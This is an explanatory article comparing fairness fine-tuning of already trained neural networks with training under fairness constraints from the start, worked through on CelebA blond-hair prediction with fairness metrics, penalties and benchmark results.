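# Fine-tuning a trained model for fairness versus training with fairness constraints from the start

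## What are the two approaches, and how is fairness measured?

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to a category, such as whether an applicant will repay a loan or whether a face has blond hair. Developers usually build one by training it, adjusting its numerical weights until its outputs match the labels on a large collection of examples. A classifier with high overall accuracy can still make far more mistakes about women than about men, or about one ethnic group than another. Researchers in algorithmic fairness try to measure and reduce such disparities.

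Developers can try to make a neural network fairer in two ways. They can include a fairness term in training from the first step, or they can train the network as usual and then adjust some or all of its weights. The second approach usually takes less computation. Researchers ran most of the direct tests of whether it works as well between 2020 and 2024, often on the same photographs.

### The running example: blond hair in CelebA

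CelebA is a public collection of 202,599 celebrity photographs from 2015, with 40 yes-or-no attributes marked on each. The task is to predict one attribute, blond hair. Sex is the sensitive attribute, the personal characteristic across which researchers compare the model's behaviour. A "group" below means a combination of label and sensitive attribute, such as blond men, while "demographic group" means all the men or all the women. Mao, Deng and colleagues (2023), in *Last-Layer Fairness Fine-tuning is Simple and Effective for Neural Networks*, list the counts:

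| Group | Training | Validation | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-blond women | 71,629 | 8,535 | 9,767 |
| Non-blond men | 66,874 | 8,276 | 7,535 |
| Blond women | 22,880 | 2,874 | 2,480 |
| Blond men | 1,387 | 182 | 180 |
| All | 162,770 | 19,867 | 19,962 |

In the training set, 24.2% of the women and 2.0% of the men are blond. A network can therefore do well by treating a feminine face as evidence of blond hair, but this shortcut fails on blond men. Withholding the sex label does not help, because the network can infer sex from the face. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, call such indirect signals "redundant encodings".

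Classifying hair colour is a stand-in for higher-stakes decisions such as hiring, and it is useful because the data are large, public and imbalanced. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) used the task in this form, and *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) still reports results on CelebA.

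CelebA's labels are rough, though. In *Consistency and Accuracy of CelebA Attribute Values* (Wu, Bezold and colleagues, 2022), two people labeled the same 1,000 pictures and disagreed about blond hair on 101 of them. CelebA's own labels for blond hair contradict each other in 112 of 5,068 pairs of duplicate faces. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) also warns of inaccurate labels. Rare groups are especially vulnerable to such errors. If the hair label were wrong for just 1% of the men in the training set, about 680 pictures would be mislabeled, half as many as there are blond men.

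### Standard training and the rare group

Standard training, or empirical risk minimisation (ERM), looks for the weights with the lowest average loss, where the loss on one example is a number that grows as the prediction departs from the label. Sorting the CelebA training examples by group shows what the average consists of:

average loss = 0.440 × (loss on non-blond women) + 0.411 × (loss on non-blond men) + 0.141 × (loss on blond women) + 0.0085 × (loss on blond men)

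Each loss on the right is the mean within that group. If a change of weights raises the loss on blond men by 1, the average rises by 0.0085, and lowering the loss on non-blond women by only 0.02 more than offsets that. A classifier that got every blond man wrong and everybody else right would still be 99.1% accurate.

Sagawa and colleagues trained ResNet-50, a standard image network, this way. Its accuracy on the test pictures was 94.8% on average but 41.1% on the group where it did worst. On the training pictures, its worst-group accuracy was 99.9%. The small coefficient therefore cannot fully explain the poor test result, because a large network can fit its rare training examples and still fail on new ones like them.

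All the layers of the network but the last turn a picture into a vector of features, called the representation. The last layer multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results to get a score, and the classifier predicts "blond" when the score passes a threshold. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2022) bases its method on this division. The representation may hold good information about hair even when the last layer relies on features that indicate sex, in which case a developer could correct the last layer alone.

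### Where a developer can intervene

Constrained training, also called in-processing, adds a fairness penalty or constraint to the objective and trains the whole network under it. "From the start" means from the first step of training on the task in question, so the network may already have been pretrained on other data. For example, the CelebA models of Kirichenko and colleagues were pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs.

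Fairness fine-tuning starts with a network already trained on the task and changes some or all of its weights to reduce a disparity. In last-layer fine-tuning, the representation stays frozen. *Intra-Processing Methods for Debiasing Neural Networks* (Savani, White and Govindarajulu, 2020) introduced the name "intra-processing" for this family. It defines an intra-processing algorithm as one that takes a trained model and validation data and returns new weights, whereas an in-processing algorithm takes training and validation data and returns a model. *BiMi Sheets* (2025), a proposal for documenting bias-mitigation methods, instead uses "intra-processing" for changes made when the model is already in use, with no further training.

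Two related approaches do not change the training procedure. Pre-processing, or data correction, changes the data before training, for instance by relabelling or reweighting some examples. Post-processing changes only the model's outputs. Hardt and colleagues do this by choosing a separate, sometimes randomised, score threshold for each demographic group. Their method requires knowing each person's sensitive attribute when the decision is made.

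| Approach | What the developer changes | Weights affected | Data that must carry the sensitive attribute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data correction | Training examples | All, through ordinary training | Training data |
| Constrained training | Training objective | All | Training data |
| Fairness fine-tuning | An already trained network | Some or all | Fine-tuning data |
| Last-layer fine-tuning | The final layer only | Last layer | Fine-tuning data |
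| Post-processing | Outputs | None | Adjustment data, and each new person |

The methods need more labels than the last column suggests. As Kirichenko and colleagues point out, nearly all methods for this kind of problem, even those that train without group labels, use group-labelled data to choose their settings. In practice, the choice is often between labelling 160,000 pictures and labelling a few thousand or fewer.

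Constrained training is generally considered the better approach. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) states that in-processing typically achieves the best trade-off between accuracy and fairness because it optimises both at once. In their survey, Pessach and Shmueli (2020) likewise describe post-processing as typically inferior because it comes so late in the process, but the benchmark studies they review found no method that was best in every case. Mao and colleagues write that most fairness research has used classical models and simple datasets, so it is unclear how far the general view applies to large neural networks.

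### What each portion of the data is for

Training data is used to fit the model's weights, and validation data is used to choose settings that training does not determine, such as the strength of a penalty or when to stop. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* chooses both by the highest worst-group accuracy on validation data. Test data should be used only for the final measurement. CelebA's recommended split also keeps all images of each celebrity in one portion, so a network cannot raise its test accuracy by recognising people from the training data.

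A balanced set contains the same number of examples from each group. Mao and colleagues use one with 1,569 pictures per group, 6,276 in all, because there are 1,387 pictures of blond men in the training set and 182 in the validation set. The network has already trained on most of those pictures, so a good result on the balanced set is weak evidence of how it will perform on new ones. Kirichenko and colleagues draw their balanced set only from validation data. This keeps it separate from the pictures used to learn the representation, but limits it to 182 pictures per group on CelebA. In both cases, validation pictures used for fine-tuning are no longer unseen.

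The test set is also limited because it contains only 180 blond men. One more correct answer raises the accuracy on that group by more than half a percentage point, and if the true accuracy were 80%, the standard error from sampling alone would be about three points.

### Four metrics on one small table

A disparity metric measures how differently a model treats demographic groups, with zero meaning no measured difference. The table below, based on a loan example in *Fairness Metrics* (Garg, Villasenor and Foggo, 2020), shows invented results for a classifier on 100 women and 100 men.

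| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Blond, predicted blond (true positives) | 36 | 5 |
| Blond, predicted not blond (false negatives) | 4 | 5 |
| Not blond, predicted blond (false positives) | 6 | 3 |
| Not blond, predicted not blond (true negatives) | 54 | 87 |

**Equalized-odds difference.** The true positive rate is the share of blond people the classifier labels blond: 36/40 = 0.90 for women and 5/10 = 0.50 for men. The false positive rate is the share of non-blond people it labels blond: 6/60 = 0.10 for women and 3/90 = 0.03 for men. Equalized odds, a criterion from Hardt and colleagues, holds when both rates match across demographic groups. The equalized-odds difference is the larger of the two gaps, here 0.40. Savani and colleagues instead average the two gaps, which would give 0.23 on the same table.

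The **accuracy-equality difference** is the gap in error rate between groups. The classifier gets 10 of 100 women wrong and 8 of 100 men, a difference of 0.02. The error rate is slightly lower for men, even though the classifier misses half of the blond men, because most of the men are not blond. Pessach and Shmueli describe the same pattern in COMPAS, a tool that US courts use to predict reoffending. Its accuracy was similar for African-American and white defendants, but it falsely predicted future crime about twice as often for African-Americans.

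The **demographic parity gap** is the difference between the shares of women and men the classifier calls blond, whatever their real hair colour. It calls 42% of the women and 8% of the men blond, so the gap is 0.34. Even a perfect classifier would have a gap of 0.30 on this table and about 0.22 on the CelebA training set, because more of the women are blond. Hardt and colleagues raise this objection to demographic parity. They also note that a lender could satisfy it by accepting qualified applicants from one demographic group and unqualified ones from another, as long as the percentages match. Mao and colleagues leave the metric out of their experiments for such reasons.

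**Worst-group accuracy.** The accuracies are 90% for blond women, 90% for non-blond women, 97% for non-blond men and 50% for blond men, so the worst-group accuracy is 50%. Higher is better, because this measure is an accuracy, while the other three measures are gaps.

### When the metrics disagree

Suppose a developer lowers the threshold for men until the classifier finds 9 of the 10 blond men, but also produces 15 false positives among the other 90 men. The next table compares this adjusted version with the original, a perfect classifier, and one that labels every picture "not blond".

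| Classifier | Overall accuracy | Equalized-odds difference | Accuracy-equality difference | Demographic parity gap | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 91% | 0.40 | 0.02 | 0.34 | 50% |
| Lower threshold for men | 87% | 0.07 | 0.06 | 0.18 | 83% |
| Perfect | 100% | 0 | 0 | 0.30 | 100% |
| Always "not blond" | 75% | 0 | 0.30 | 0 | 0% |

The adjustment makes the classifier much fairer by equalized odds but less fair by accuracy equality. Fairness gaps can mislead when read without accuracy, since the useless classifier in the bottom row gets a perfect score of zero on two of the three.

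Some of this conflict is unavoidable. Let a classifier satisfy equalized odds exactly, with true positive rate *t* and false positive rate *f* for both sexes, and let *p* be the base rate, the share of a demographic group that really is blond. The classifier then calls a share *tp* + *f*(1 − *p*) of that demographic group blond. Subtracting men from women leaves

demographic parity gap = (*t* − *f*) × (difference in base rates)

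which is zero only if the base rates are equal or if *t* = *f*, meaning that the prediction carries no information about hair. *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness* (2018) gives the general form of this result. The same subtraction for error rates gives (1 − *t* − *f*) × (difference in base rates), ignoring the sign. With CelebA's training base rates, *t* = 0.90 and *f* = 0.05, the parity gap comes to 0.19 and the accuracy-equality difference to 0.01. So equalized odds and demographic parity collide hard on this task, while equalized odds and accuracy equality can very nearly coexist.

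Bell (2023) argues in *The Possibility of Fairness* that, if a small margin of error is allowed, many models can match false positive rates, false negative rates and the reliability of positive predictions across groups at the same time, even when base rates differ moderately. A gap of 0.19 is too large to count as a small margin, so a developer facing one has to choose which of these measures to match. Equalized odds treats the recorded labels as true, which, as Pessach and Shmueli observe, assumes that no bias went into producing them. That assumption is acceptable for hair colour but much harder to justify for past hiring decisions or arrests.

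*When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) reports the demographic parity and equalized-odds differences for every domain it covers, because a single metric can hide the trade-off that practitioners most need to see. "Fairer" therefore always means fairer by a specific metric on a specific portion of the data.

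## How is a fairness constraint built into training?

Constrained training changes the quantity that the training procedure minimises. In its most common form, that quantity is

total loss = prediction loss + *α* × penalty

The penalty grows with the disparity between demographic groups, and the developer chooses its weight *α* before training begins. Setting *α* to zero gives standard training.

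### One gradient step

A network learns in many small steps. At each step, the training program runs a batch of pictures through the network and calculates the total loss on that batch. It then calculates the gradient, which shows how the total loss would change if each of the network's weights rose slightly, and adjusts all the weights to bring the loss down:

new weights = old weights − step size × (gradient of prediction loss + *α* × gradient of penalty)

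For accuracy equality, Cherepanova, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *Technical Challenges for Training Fair Neural Networks*, use the equal-loss penalty, which is the absolute difference between the two demographic groups' mean losses. Women make up 58.1% of the CelebA training pictures and men 41.9%. If the loss on women is currently the higher one, the total comes to

total loss = (0.581 + *α*) × (loss on women) + (0.419 − *α*) × (loss on men)

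So the penalty amounts to reweighting the data. Once *α* exceeds 0.419, the coefficient on men's loss turns negative, and part of each training step pushes the model towards worse predictions for men until the two groups' losses are equal. Mao and colleagues tried values of *α* from 0.5 to 10, all above 0.419, although the exact threshold would differ in their case because their prediction loss is weighted.

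### Why error rates need a substitute

A developer who wants equal error rates across groups cannot penalise the gap directly, because training relies on gradients. Suppose the network gives a blond man a 0.46 probability of being blond, and the threshold is 0.5. A small change in the weights might raise that to 0.47, but the picture still counts as one error. The error rate changes only when a probability crosses the threshold, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere and does not indicate how to adjust the weights. Cherepanova and colleagues therefore penalise the difference in loss.

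Another substitute counts fractions of errors. The blond man with a probability of 0.46 counts as 0.54 of a miss, and the sum of these fractions changes smoothly. The smoothed miss rate can still be far from the real one. If ten blond men each score 0.49 and ten blond women each score 0.51, the network misses every man and no woman, yet the smoothed miss rates differ by only 0.02.

*Addressing Fairness in Classification with a Model-Agnostic Multi-Objective Algorithm* (2020) shows a similar problem for demographic parity. It compares the true gap with several substitutes across a family of linear classifiers on synthetic data, and the existing substitutes match it poorly. One of them replaces each yes-or-no prediction with the raw score, so one extreme score can outweigh many ordinary ones. The paper's own substitute passes positive scores through a hyperbolic tangent, a curve that levels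 off, and matches the true gap more closely.

The worst-group objective, also called min-max, has no penalty weight:

minimise the largest of the groups' mean losses

At each step, the program finds the group with the highest loss and updates the model using only that group's gradient. Cherepanova and colleagues take the maximum loss over two demographic groups, while Mao and colleagues take it over all four combinations of label and sex. This choice matters a great deal on CelebA because the few blond men barely affect the mean loss on all men, whereas the four-group version computes their loss separately.

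### A penalty that measures the wrong thing

Cherepanova and colleagues and Mao and colleagues print the same penalty for equalized odds, which they take from Padala and Gujar (2018), in *FNNC*. It adds a term for false positives to a term for misses. With *p* for the predicted probability of "blond", the term for misses is the absolute difference between

(sum of 1 − *p* over blond men) / (number of men)

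and the same fraction for women. Equalized odds concerns the share of blond men that the classifier misses, so the denominator should be the number of blond men. Padala and Gujar's written definition does condition on the true label, but their formula divides by the size of the whole demographic group.

The following is a deduction from the printed formula. Dividing a group's misses by all its members, rather than only the blond ones, multiplies its miss rate by the share of the group that is blond, which is 2.0% for men and 24.2% for women in the CelebA training set. The table is based on the assumption that the smoothed miss rates equal the real ones.

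| Data | Miss rate, blond men | Miss rate, blond women | True gap | Men's fraction | Women's fraction | Penalty term |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training set | 60% | 5% | 0.55 | 0.0122 | 0.0121 | 0.0001 |
| Training set | 20% | 20% | 0 | 0.004 | 0.048 | 0.044 |
| Balanced set | 60% | 5% | 0.55 | 0.300 | 0.025 | 0.275 |

On the training set, a classifier that misses 60% of blond men and 5% of blond women gets almost no penalty, because the penalty is zero when the miss rate for men is about twelve times the rate for women. A classifier that misses both at the same rate gets a penalty several hundred times larger. On a balanced set, half of each demographic group is blond, so the formula gives exactly half the true gap, a harmless error that doubling *α* corrects.

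The code may divide by the right number even though the formula printed in the papers does not. Mao and colleagues measure their results with the correct rates, so the error does not affect how they calculate the disparities they report. But if their code follows the printed formula, the error complicates their comparison of approaches, because they trained the whole network with this penalty on imbalanced data, but applied it in their preferred last-layer method to a balanced set, where it works properly.

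Fairness is also hard to measure on small batches. Padala and Gujar point out that a fairness measure has no meaning for a single example, and they used batches of 500 or 1,000. Blond men are 0.85% of the CelebA training set, so a random batch of 128 pictures contains about one on average, and a third of such batches contain none. A developer can avoid this by drawing a fixed number of examples from each group for each batch.

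### Matching whole distributions of scores

MinDiff, a method from Google, penalises the distance between two demographic groups' score distributions. Prost, Qian and colleagues (2019), in *Toward a better trade-off between performance and fairness with kernel-based distribution matching*, measure this distance with the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD):

MMD = (mean similarity among men) + (mean similarity among women) − 2 × (mean similarity between men and women)

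The similarity of two scores *x* and *x′* is exp(−(*x* − *x′*)²/*l*²), with *l* = 0.1 in the experiment. Identical scores have a similarity of 1, scores 0.1 apart have 0.37, and scores 0.3 apart have about 0.0001. If the two distributions are the same, the MMD is zero and any threshold gives men and women the same rate.

The comparison covers only examples with the same true label, so base rates do not distort it. Prost and colleagues used negative examples, which targets the gap in false positive rates. *Fairness via In-Processing in the Over-parameterized Regime* (Veldanda, Brugere and colleagues, 2022) applied MinDiff to CelebA by comparing the scores of blond men and blond women, which targets the gap in miss rates. *Group Fairness Meets the Black Box* (2025) covers equalized odds in full by matching distributions within every true class. With more than two demographic groups, it matches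 each group's distribution to the overall distribution.

Prost and colleagues tested MinDiff on Adult, a dataset of more than 40,000 census records used to predict whether a person earns over $50,000. Under standard training, their small network reached 84.5% accuracy, with a gap of 0.12 between men's and women's false positive rates. An earlier penalty, based on the correlation between score and sex, never brought the gap below 0.02, and at its strongest it cut accuracy to about 65%. With the MMD penalty, the gap fell below 0.01 while accuracy stayed above 83%. These figures are averages over twenty training runs for each penalty weight.

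Veldanda and colleagues found that MinDiff was very sensitive to batch size in smaller networks and almost entirely ineffective in networks large enough to fit all their training data.

The MMD also gives little guidance when scores are far apart. Suppose every blond man scores 0.4 and every blond woman 0.9. The MMD is then almost exactly 2, its maximum, and it is still almost 2 if the men's scores rise to 0.5, so the gradient is close to zero. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Cauchy-Schwarz Fairness Regularizer*, combine the same three mean similarities differently:

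CS divergence = log(similarity among men) + log(similarity among women) − 2 × log(similarity between men and women)

With the same similarity function, the CS divergence in this example is 50 and falls to 32 when the men's scores rise to 0.5, so the gradient stays large. Real scores are more spread out, which makes the contrast less extreme.

Liu and colleagues compared the CS penalty with four others, using ten random splits of each dataset. On Adult, with sex as the sensitive attribute, standard training gave 85.6% accuracy and a demographic parity gap of 16.5 percentage points. A penalty on the demographic parity gap cut that gap to 1.3 points but more than doubled the gap in true positive rates. The CS penalty left a parity gap of 2.4 points but cut the gap in true positive rates by 73%, with 83.3% accuracy. It was a good compromise between the metrics, though not the best on every one.

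The theoretical argument is less convincing than these results. It shows that the CS divergence between two normal distributions is never larger than the Kullback-Leibler divergence, another common distance, but a smaller number for the same pair of distributions does not in itself make a classifier fairer. The penalty weight still needs tuning. On Adult, raising it from 0.01 to 0.05 cut the parity gap from 6.7 to 2.8 points, but raising it further to 0.1 made fairness worse.

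### Fixed weights and true constraints

A penalty weight does not say how large a gap is acceptable. A constraint does: minimise the prediction loss, subject to a gap of at most *ε*. The usual way to train a network under a constraint is to replace the fixed weight with a Lagrange multiplier *λ*, which changes during training:

total loss = prediction loss + *λ* × (gap − *ε*)

new *λ* = old *λ* + step size × (gap − *ε*), but never below zero

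Suppose the limit is 0.05 and the step size for *λ* is 0.1. While the gap is 0.40, *λ* rises by 0.035 at every step, giving fairness more weight. If the gap drops to 0.03, *λ* falls by 0.002 per step and the balance shifts back toward prediction loss. Padala and Gujar trained their networks this way. Cherepanova et al. and Mao et al. kept the formula but held the weight constant.

Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, argue that fixed weights are the wrong default whenever a requirement is non-negotiable. They compared fixed penalty weights with a multiplier updated during training, on a two-class task in which the average predicted probability of one class had to be at least 70%. They tried 20 penalty weights spanning six orders of magnitude, and none brought the average within a percentage point of the target. The 14 smallest left it between about 50% and 54%,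 and the six largest raised it to 75% or more. When the same 20 numbers were used as step sizes for the multiplier, 15 of them hit the target. Accuracy was 84% with the multiplier and 74% with the penalty weight that came closest to the target. They acknowledge that a finer search might well have found a suitable weight, but each attempt takes a full training run. In another example, where at least half of a network's weights had to be zero, the search for a penalty weight took seven runs. Using the multiplier added about 2% to 5% to the time of a run.

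For some problems, no fixed weight works. Ramirez and colleagues give the example of minimising cos *x* between 0 and π/2 while keeping sin *x* below a limit. The solution lies inside the interval, but cos *x* + *c* sin *x* is always lowest at one of the two ends, so every fixed weight *c* either breaks the limit or satisfies it by more than necessary. Training a neural network can present the same difficulty, though it is hard to know in advance whether a particular fairness task will.

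Ramirez and colleagues also argue that constraints make developers more accountable. Raising the permitted gap visibly relaxes the requirement, whereas a developer can call lowering a penalty weight routine tuning. However, multipliers can oscillate, especially when each batch gives only a noisy estimate of the gap, and a constraint that holds on training data may fail on new data. The researchers accept both objections but reply that penalties have the same problem with new data.

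A multiplier also enforces only the formula the developer wrote. With the misprinted equalized-odds term and a limit of 0.01, the classifier that misses 60% of blond men and 5% of blond women would satisfy the constraint.

### How well do constrained optimisers work in practice?

In *Benchmarking Stochastic Approximation Algorithms for Fairness-Constrained Training of Deep Neural Networks*, Kliachkin, Lepšová and colleagues (2026) tested four constrained training methods on US census survey data. The task was to predict whether each of 17,917 people in Oklahoma earned over $50,000, and the constraint limited the difference in loss between white and non-white people. They used a small network with two hidden layers, ran every method ten times, and drew the same number of examples from each group when estimating the constraint.

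The table gives average results on the test data. The separation score combines the gaps in true and false positive rates, and a score of zero means equalized odds.

| Method | Error rate | Separation score |
|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 20.9% | 0.155 |
| Fixed penalty | 21.1% | 0.141 |
| Switching subgradient | 21.2% | 0.168 |
| Smoothed augmented Lagrangian | 22.3% | 0.108 |
| Stochastic Ghost | 23.9% | 0.123 |
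| Plain augmented Lagrangian | 24.4% | 0.114 |

Augmented Lagrangian methods add a squared penalty to the multiplier term to make training more stable. The smoothed version gave the best compromise between fairness and accuracy. It reduced the separation score, which measures group differences in true and false positive rates, by about 30% while raising error by 1.4 percentage points. The switching subgradient method reduces the constraint violation whenever it exceeds a tolerance, and reduces prediction loss otherwise. It came closest to equalizing losses between groups, as the constraint required, but its separation score was no better than that of standard training.

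A second test used data from Virginia and treated marital status, with five categories, as the sensitive attribute. After tuning, the fixed penalty performed about as well as the constrained methods, although it eventually broke one of the limits on the test data. The practical advantage of multipliers is therefore more that they are easier to tune than that they produce better final models. Kliachkin and colleagues note that no existing algorithm has a mathematical guarantee for this setting, because the loss surfaces of neural networks are neither smooth nor convex and the program can only estimate the constraint from samples.

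### Building the constraint into the network

Troxell, Roemer and Montúfar (2026), in *Differentiable Optimization Layers for Guaranteed Fairness in Deep Learning*, add a final "fairness layer" to the network. It adjusts the raw scores for a batch to satisfy the constraint, keeping the sum of squared changes as small as possible.

For instance, a batch might contain 60 women with an average score of 1 and 40 men with an average score of 0. If the constraint requires equal averages, the layer lowers every woman's score by 0.4 and raises every man's by 0.6, so both averages become 0.6. The smaller group's scores move further because there are fewer of them to change. During training, gradients pass back through this adjustment, so the rest of the network learns to predict well with it in place.

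Troxell and colleagues tested the layer on CelebA, this time predicting whether a person is smiling while requiring nearly equal average scores across race and gender groups. On ResNet-18, a smaller relative of ResNet-50, accuracy was 90.4% with the layer and 88.5% when they trained the network normally and applied the same adjustment afterwards. The layer was also more accurate on the four other networks they tried, by 0.5 to 3 percentage points. Fixed penalties reached only about 50%, no better than chance. This last comparison puts penalties at a disadvantage, because the procedure prioritized meeting a very tight limit over accuracy, and a network can meet any such limit by giving everybody the same score.

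The word "guaranteed" in the title applies to average scores, and error rates can still differ between groups once a threshold turns scores into decisions. The layer also needs each person's demographic group at prediction time, as post-processing does, and a person's score depends on who else is in the batch. For small batches, Troxell and colleagues offer a multiplier-based procedure that instead controls the average gap over many batches. Equalized odds is even harder to guarantee because its constraint uses the true labels, which are unknown for new cases.

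### What constrained training requires

The other methods here need the sensitive attribute only during training, so an organisation can use the finished classifier without asking applicants for their race or sex. Sometimes the methods don't need the attribute for every training example. Prost and colleagues designed MinDiff for cases where only a fraction of the training data includes it.

To build a fairness constraint into training, the developer must control the training run, including the data, the code and the computing power to train the whole network. A hospital or lender that buys a finished model usually has none of these. With a fixed penalty, each new penalty weight requires a new run, so trying the five weights that Mao and colleagues list would mean training the whole network five times, before any search over learning rates or batch sizes. A multiplier shortens the search for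 a weight, but a developer who later tightens the limit, or switches from demographic parity to equalized odds, still has to retrain the network.

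## How is an already trained model fine-tuned for fairness?

Savani and colleagues illustrate the use of fairness fine-tuning with a court that uses a commercial tool to predict reoffending. The court may be unable to retrain the tool because legal or licensing terms keep the training data with the vendor, but it has its own records of who went on to reoffend. To fine-tune the tool, the court would need the network's weights and a set of cases with both the true label and the sensitive attribute, but not the original training data. If the vendor withholds the weights too, the court can only use post-processing.

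Most of the methods below share these requirements and produce a network that can classify new people without knowing their sensitive attribute. The methods differ in how much of the network they change.

### What fine-tuning tries to achieve

Savani and colleagues give each candidate network a score on validation data:

score = balanced accuracy if the bias is below 0.05, otherwise 0

Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of blond people and the share of non-blond people that the classifier labels correctly. The bias is the size of whichever disparity metric the developer chooses. In the earlier invented example of 100 women and 100 men, the original classifier has a balanced accuracy of 0.88, but its two equalized-odds gaps average 0.23, so it scores 0. The version with a lower threshold for men has the same balanced accuracy and an average gap of 0.03, so it scores 0.88.

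One of their metrics, the average odds difference, is flawed because it averages the signed gaps in true positive and false positive rates, so opposite gaps cancel. Suppose a classifier correctly labels 90% of blond women but 70% of blond men as blond, and wrongly labels 10% of non-blond women and 30% of non-blond men as blond. It is worse for men on both rates, yet its average odds difference is zero.

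### Methods that change every weight

**Random perturbation** is the simplest method. The program multiplies each weight by a separate random number from a normal distribution with mean 1 and standard deviation 0.1, so about two-thirds of the weights change by less than 10%. It then looks for the decision threshold that scores best on the validation data. It repeats this many times, always starting from the original weights, and returns the best network and its threshold. Some of the improvement may therefore come from the new threshold rather than the new weights.

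Random search suits this objective because the score, like an error rate, has no useful gradient. For example, networks with biases of 0.06 and 0.40 both score zero.

**Adversarial fine-tuning** gets a gradient by training a second network, the critic, to estimate the bias. The program alternates between two stages:

1. It draws random batches of validation data, measures the main network's actual bias on each batch, and trains the critic to predict that number from the representations of the examples in the batch.
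2. It draws new batches and updates the main network to reduce the prediction loss multiplied by a coefficient that grows with the critic's estimate.

The coefficient is the larger of 1 and

1 + *λ* × (estimated bias − 0.05 + *δ*)

where *λ* sets how strict the limit is and *δ* is a safety margin. With *λ* = 10 and *δ* = 0.01, an estimated bias of 0.24 triples the prediction loss. Bringing the estimate down to 0.14 only doubles it, so the network can cut its total loss by a third without predicting any better. Below 0.04, the coefficient stays at 1 and training continues as usual. Because the critic reads the representation, the gradient of its estimate reaches every layer except the last, which learns only from the prediction loss.

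Savani and colleagues also show that developers can convert some constrained-training methods into fine-tuning methods, as long as they work on any network and don't need special starting weights. They converted an earlier adversarial method mainly by lowering the learning rate. The critic in that method predicts each person's sensitive attribute instead of the bias.

**Bias gradient descent** does without the critic. Marcinkevičs, Ozkan and Vogt (2022), in *Debiasing Deep Chest X-Ray Classifiers using Intra- and Post-processing Methods*, replace the bias with a smooth substitute. For the gap in true positive rates, it is

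(mean predicted probability of "blond" among blond women) − (mean among blond men)

Both means cover only blond people, so this formula avoids the wrong denominator in the equalized-odds penalty that Mao and colleagues print. The program makes a few passes over the validation data with a small learning rate, adjusting all the weights to shrink the difference. The objective contains no prediction loss. The program considers accuracy only afterwards, when it returns the version with the smallest actual gap among those whose balanced accuracy stayed above a floor the developer sets. The stopping point matters because the program fixes the direction of the push at the start. If the difference begins above zero, every step pushes it down, even after it has passed zero.

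**SWiFT** (Yan, Chen and colleagues, 2025) also trains nearly all the weights, but not equally. It first estimates how much each weight contributes to bias and how much to correct prediction. It then makes large updates to weights that contribute mainly to bias and small updates to weights that matter for prediction. After fine-tuning the representation this way, SWiFT resets part of the classification head, the final portion of the network, and retrains the whole head.

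Yan and colleagues report that SWiFT beat nine other methods on both fairness and diagnostic performance in tests on four skin-disease datasets and two chest X-ray datasets from outside the training distribution. The method needs an extra dataset that includes the sensitive attribute. They call this dataset small because it was never more than 25% as large as the training set. By that standard, a small dataset for CelebA could have about 40,700 pictures, twice as many as its whole validation set.

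### Methods that change one layer or some units

**Layer-wise optimisation**, the remaining method from Savani and colleagues, searches one layer at a time. The program tries some weights for a layer, records their scores, and fits a set of small decision trees to predict the scores of untried weights. The trees also provide an estimate of how uncertain each prediction is, so the program can choose between weights that look promising and weights whose scores are uncertain. After searching each layer, it returns the best network, which differs from the original in only one layer. Searching all the layers together would be more powerful but would take too much computation.

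There is some evidence that changing a small part of a network can be enough to reduce its bias. Savani and colleagues made 1,000 random perturbations of each of ten networks and fitted a linear model to predict the bias from the changes in the weights. A small fraction of the weights accounted for most of the bias. These weights differed from network to network, even though all ten had the same design, so a developer has to find them again for every new model.

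**Pruning** removes the units, or artificial neurons, that contribute most to the disparity. Marcinkevičs and colleagues calculate how much the smooth bias measure would change if a unit's input rose slightly, and average this over the validation data. The program then proceeds as follows:

1. It removes the units that push the bias furthest in its current direction. In an ordinary fully connected layer, this means setting all of a unit's outgoing weights to zero.
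2. It chooses a new threshold and measures the actual bias and balanced accuracy.
3. It recalculates the influence of the remaining units and repeats.

As in bias gradient descent, the program returns the version with the smallest bias that keeps balanced accuracy above the floor.

### Does fine-tuning beat post-processing?

Savani and colleagues compared four fine-tuning methods with three post-processing methods on COMPAS, Adult and a bank's marketing records. They adjusted every method to take about 30 minutes and ran each one on five networks with different random starting weights. Fine-tuning did significantly better overall, sometimes even on the metric a post-processing method was designed to improve. They acknowledge that the comparison favoured fine-tuning because the fine-tuning methods directly optimised the score used to judge the results. Keeping the bias under 0.05 was also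 harder on test data than on validation data because the datasets were too small.

For CelebA, the researchers trained ResNet-18 networks to predict whether a person was smiling or young, with skin tone as the sensitive attribute. Adversarial fine-tuning tended to work better than random perturbation or layer-wise optimisation. *Debiasing Facial Prediction Models with Adversarial Fine-Tuning* (2020), a post by their company, Abacus.AI, reports that it improved accuracy and reduced bias on both tasks. The individual scores are less trustworthy because the paper's conference and full versions list the same three scores for adversarial fine-tuning, but one gives the task as smiling and the other as young.

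A conference reviewer of the paper by Savani and colleagues also asked how large the validation set had to be, since a user with enough data could instead train a new network with a fairness constraint. Another reviewer pointed to earlier work that the paper had not mentioned, including Multiaccuracy, which also corrects a trained model using validation data.

Marcinkevičs and colleagues ran a broader comparison, repeating each experiment on 20 random splits of the data. On the bank records, bias gradient descent cut the demographic parity gap between age groups from 0.18 to 0.04, while balanced accuracy stayed at 0.86. Reject option classification, a post-processing method that changes predictions close to the threshold, left a gap of 0.08 and lowered balanced accuracy to 0.66. On Adult, bias gradient descent cut the gap between men and women from 0.32 to 0.01 but lowered balanced accuracy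 from 0.82 to 0.66. Reject option classification left a gap of 0.04 and kept balanced accuracy at 0.79. So the advantage that Savani and colleagues found for fine-tuning depends on the data.

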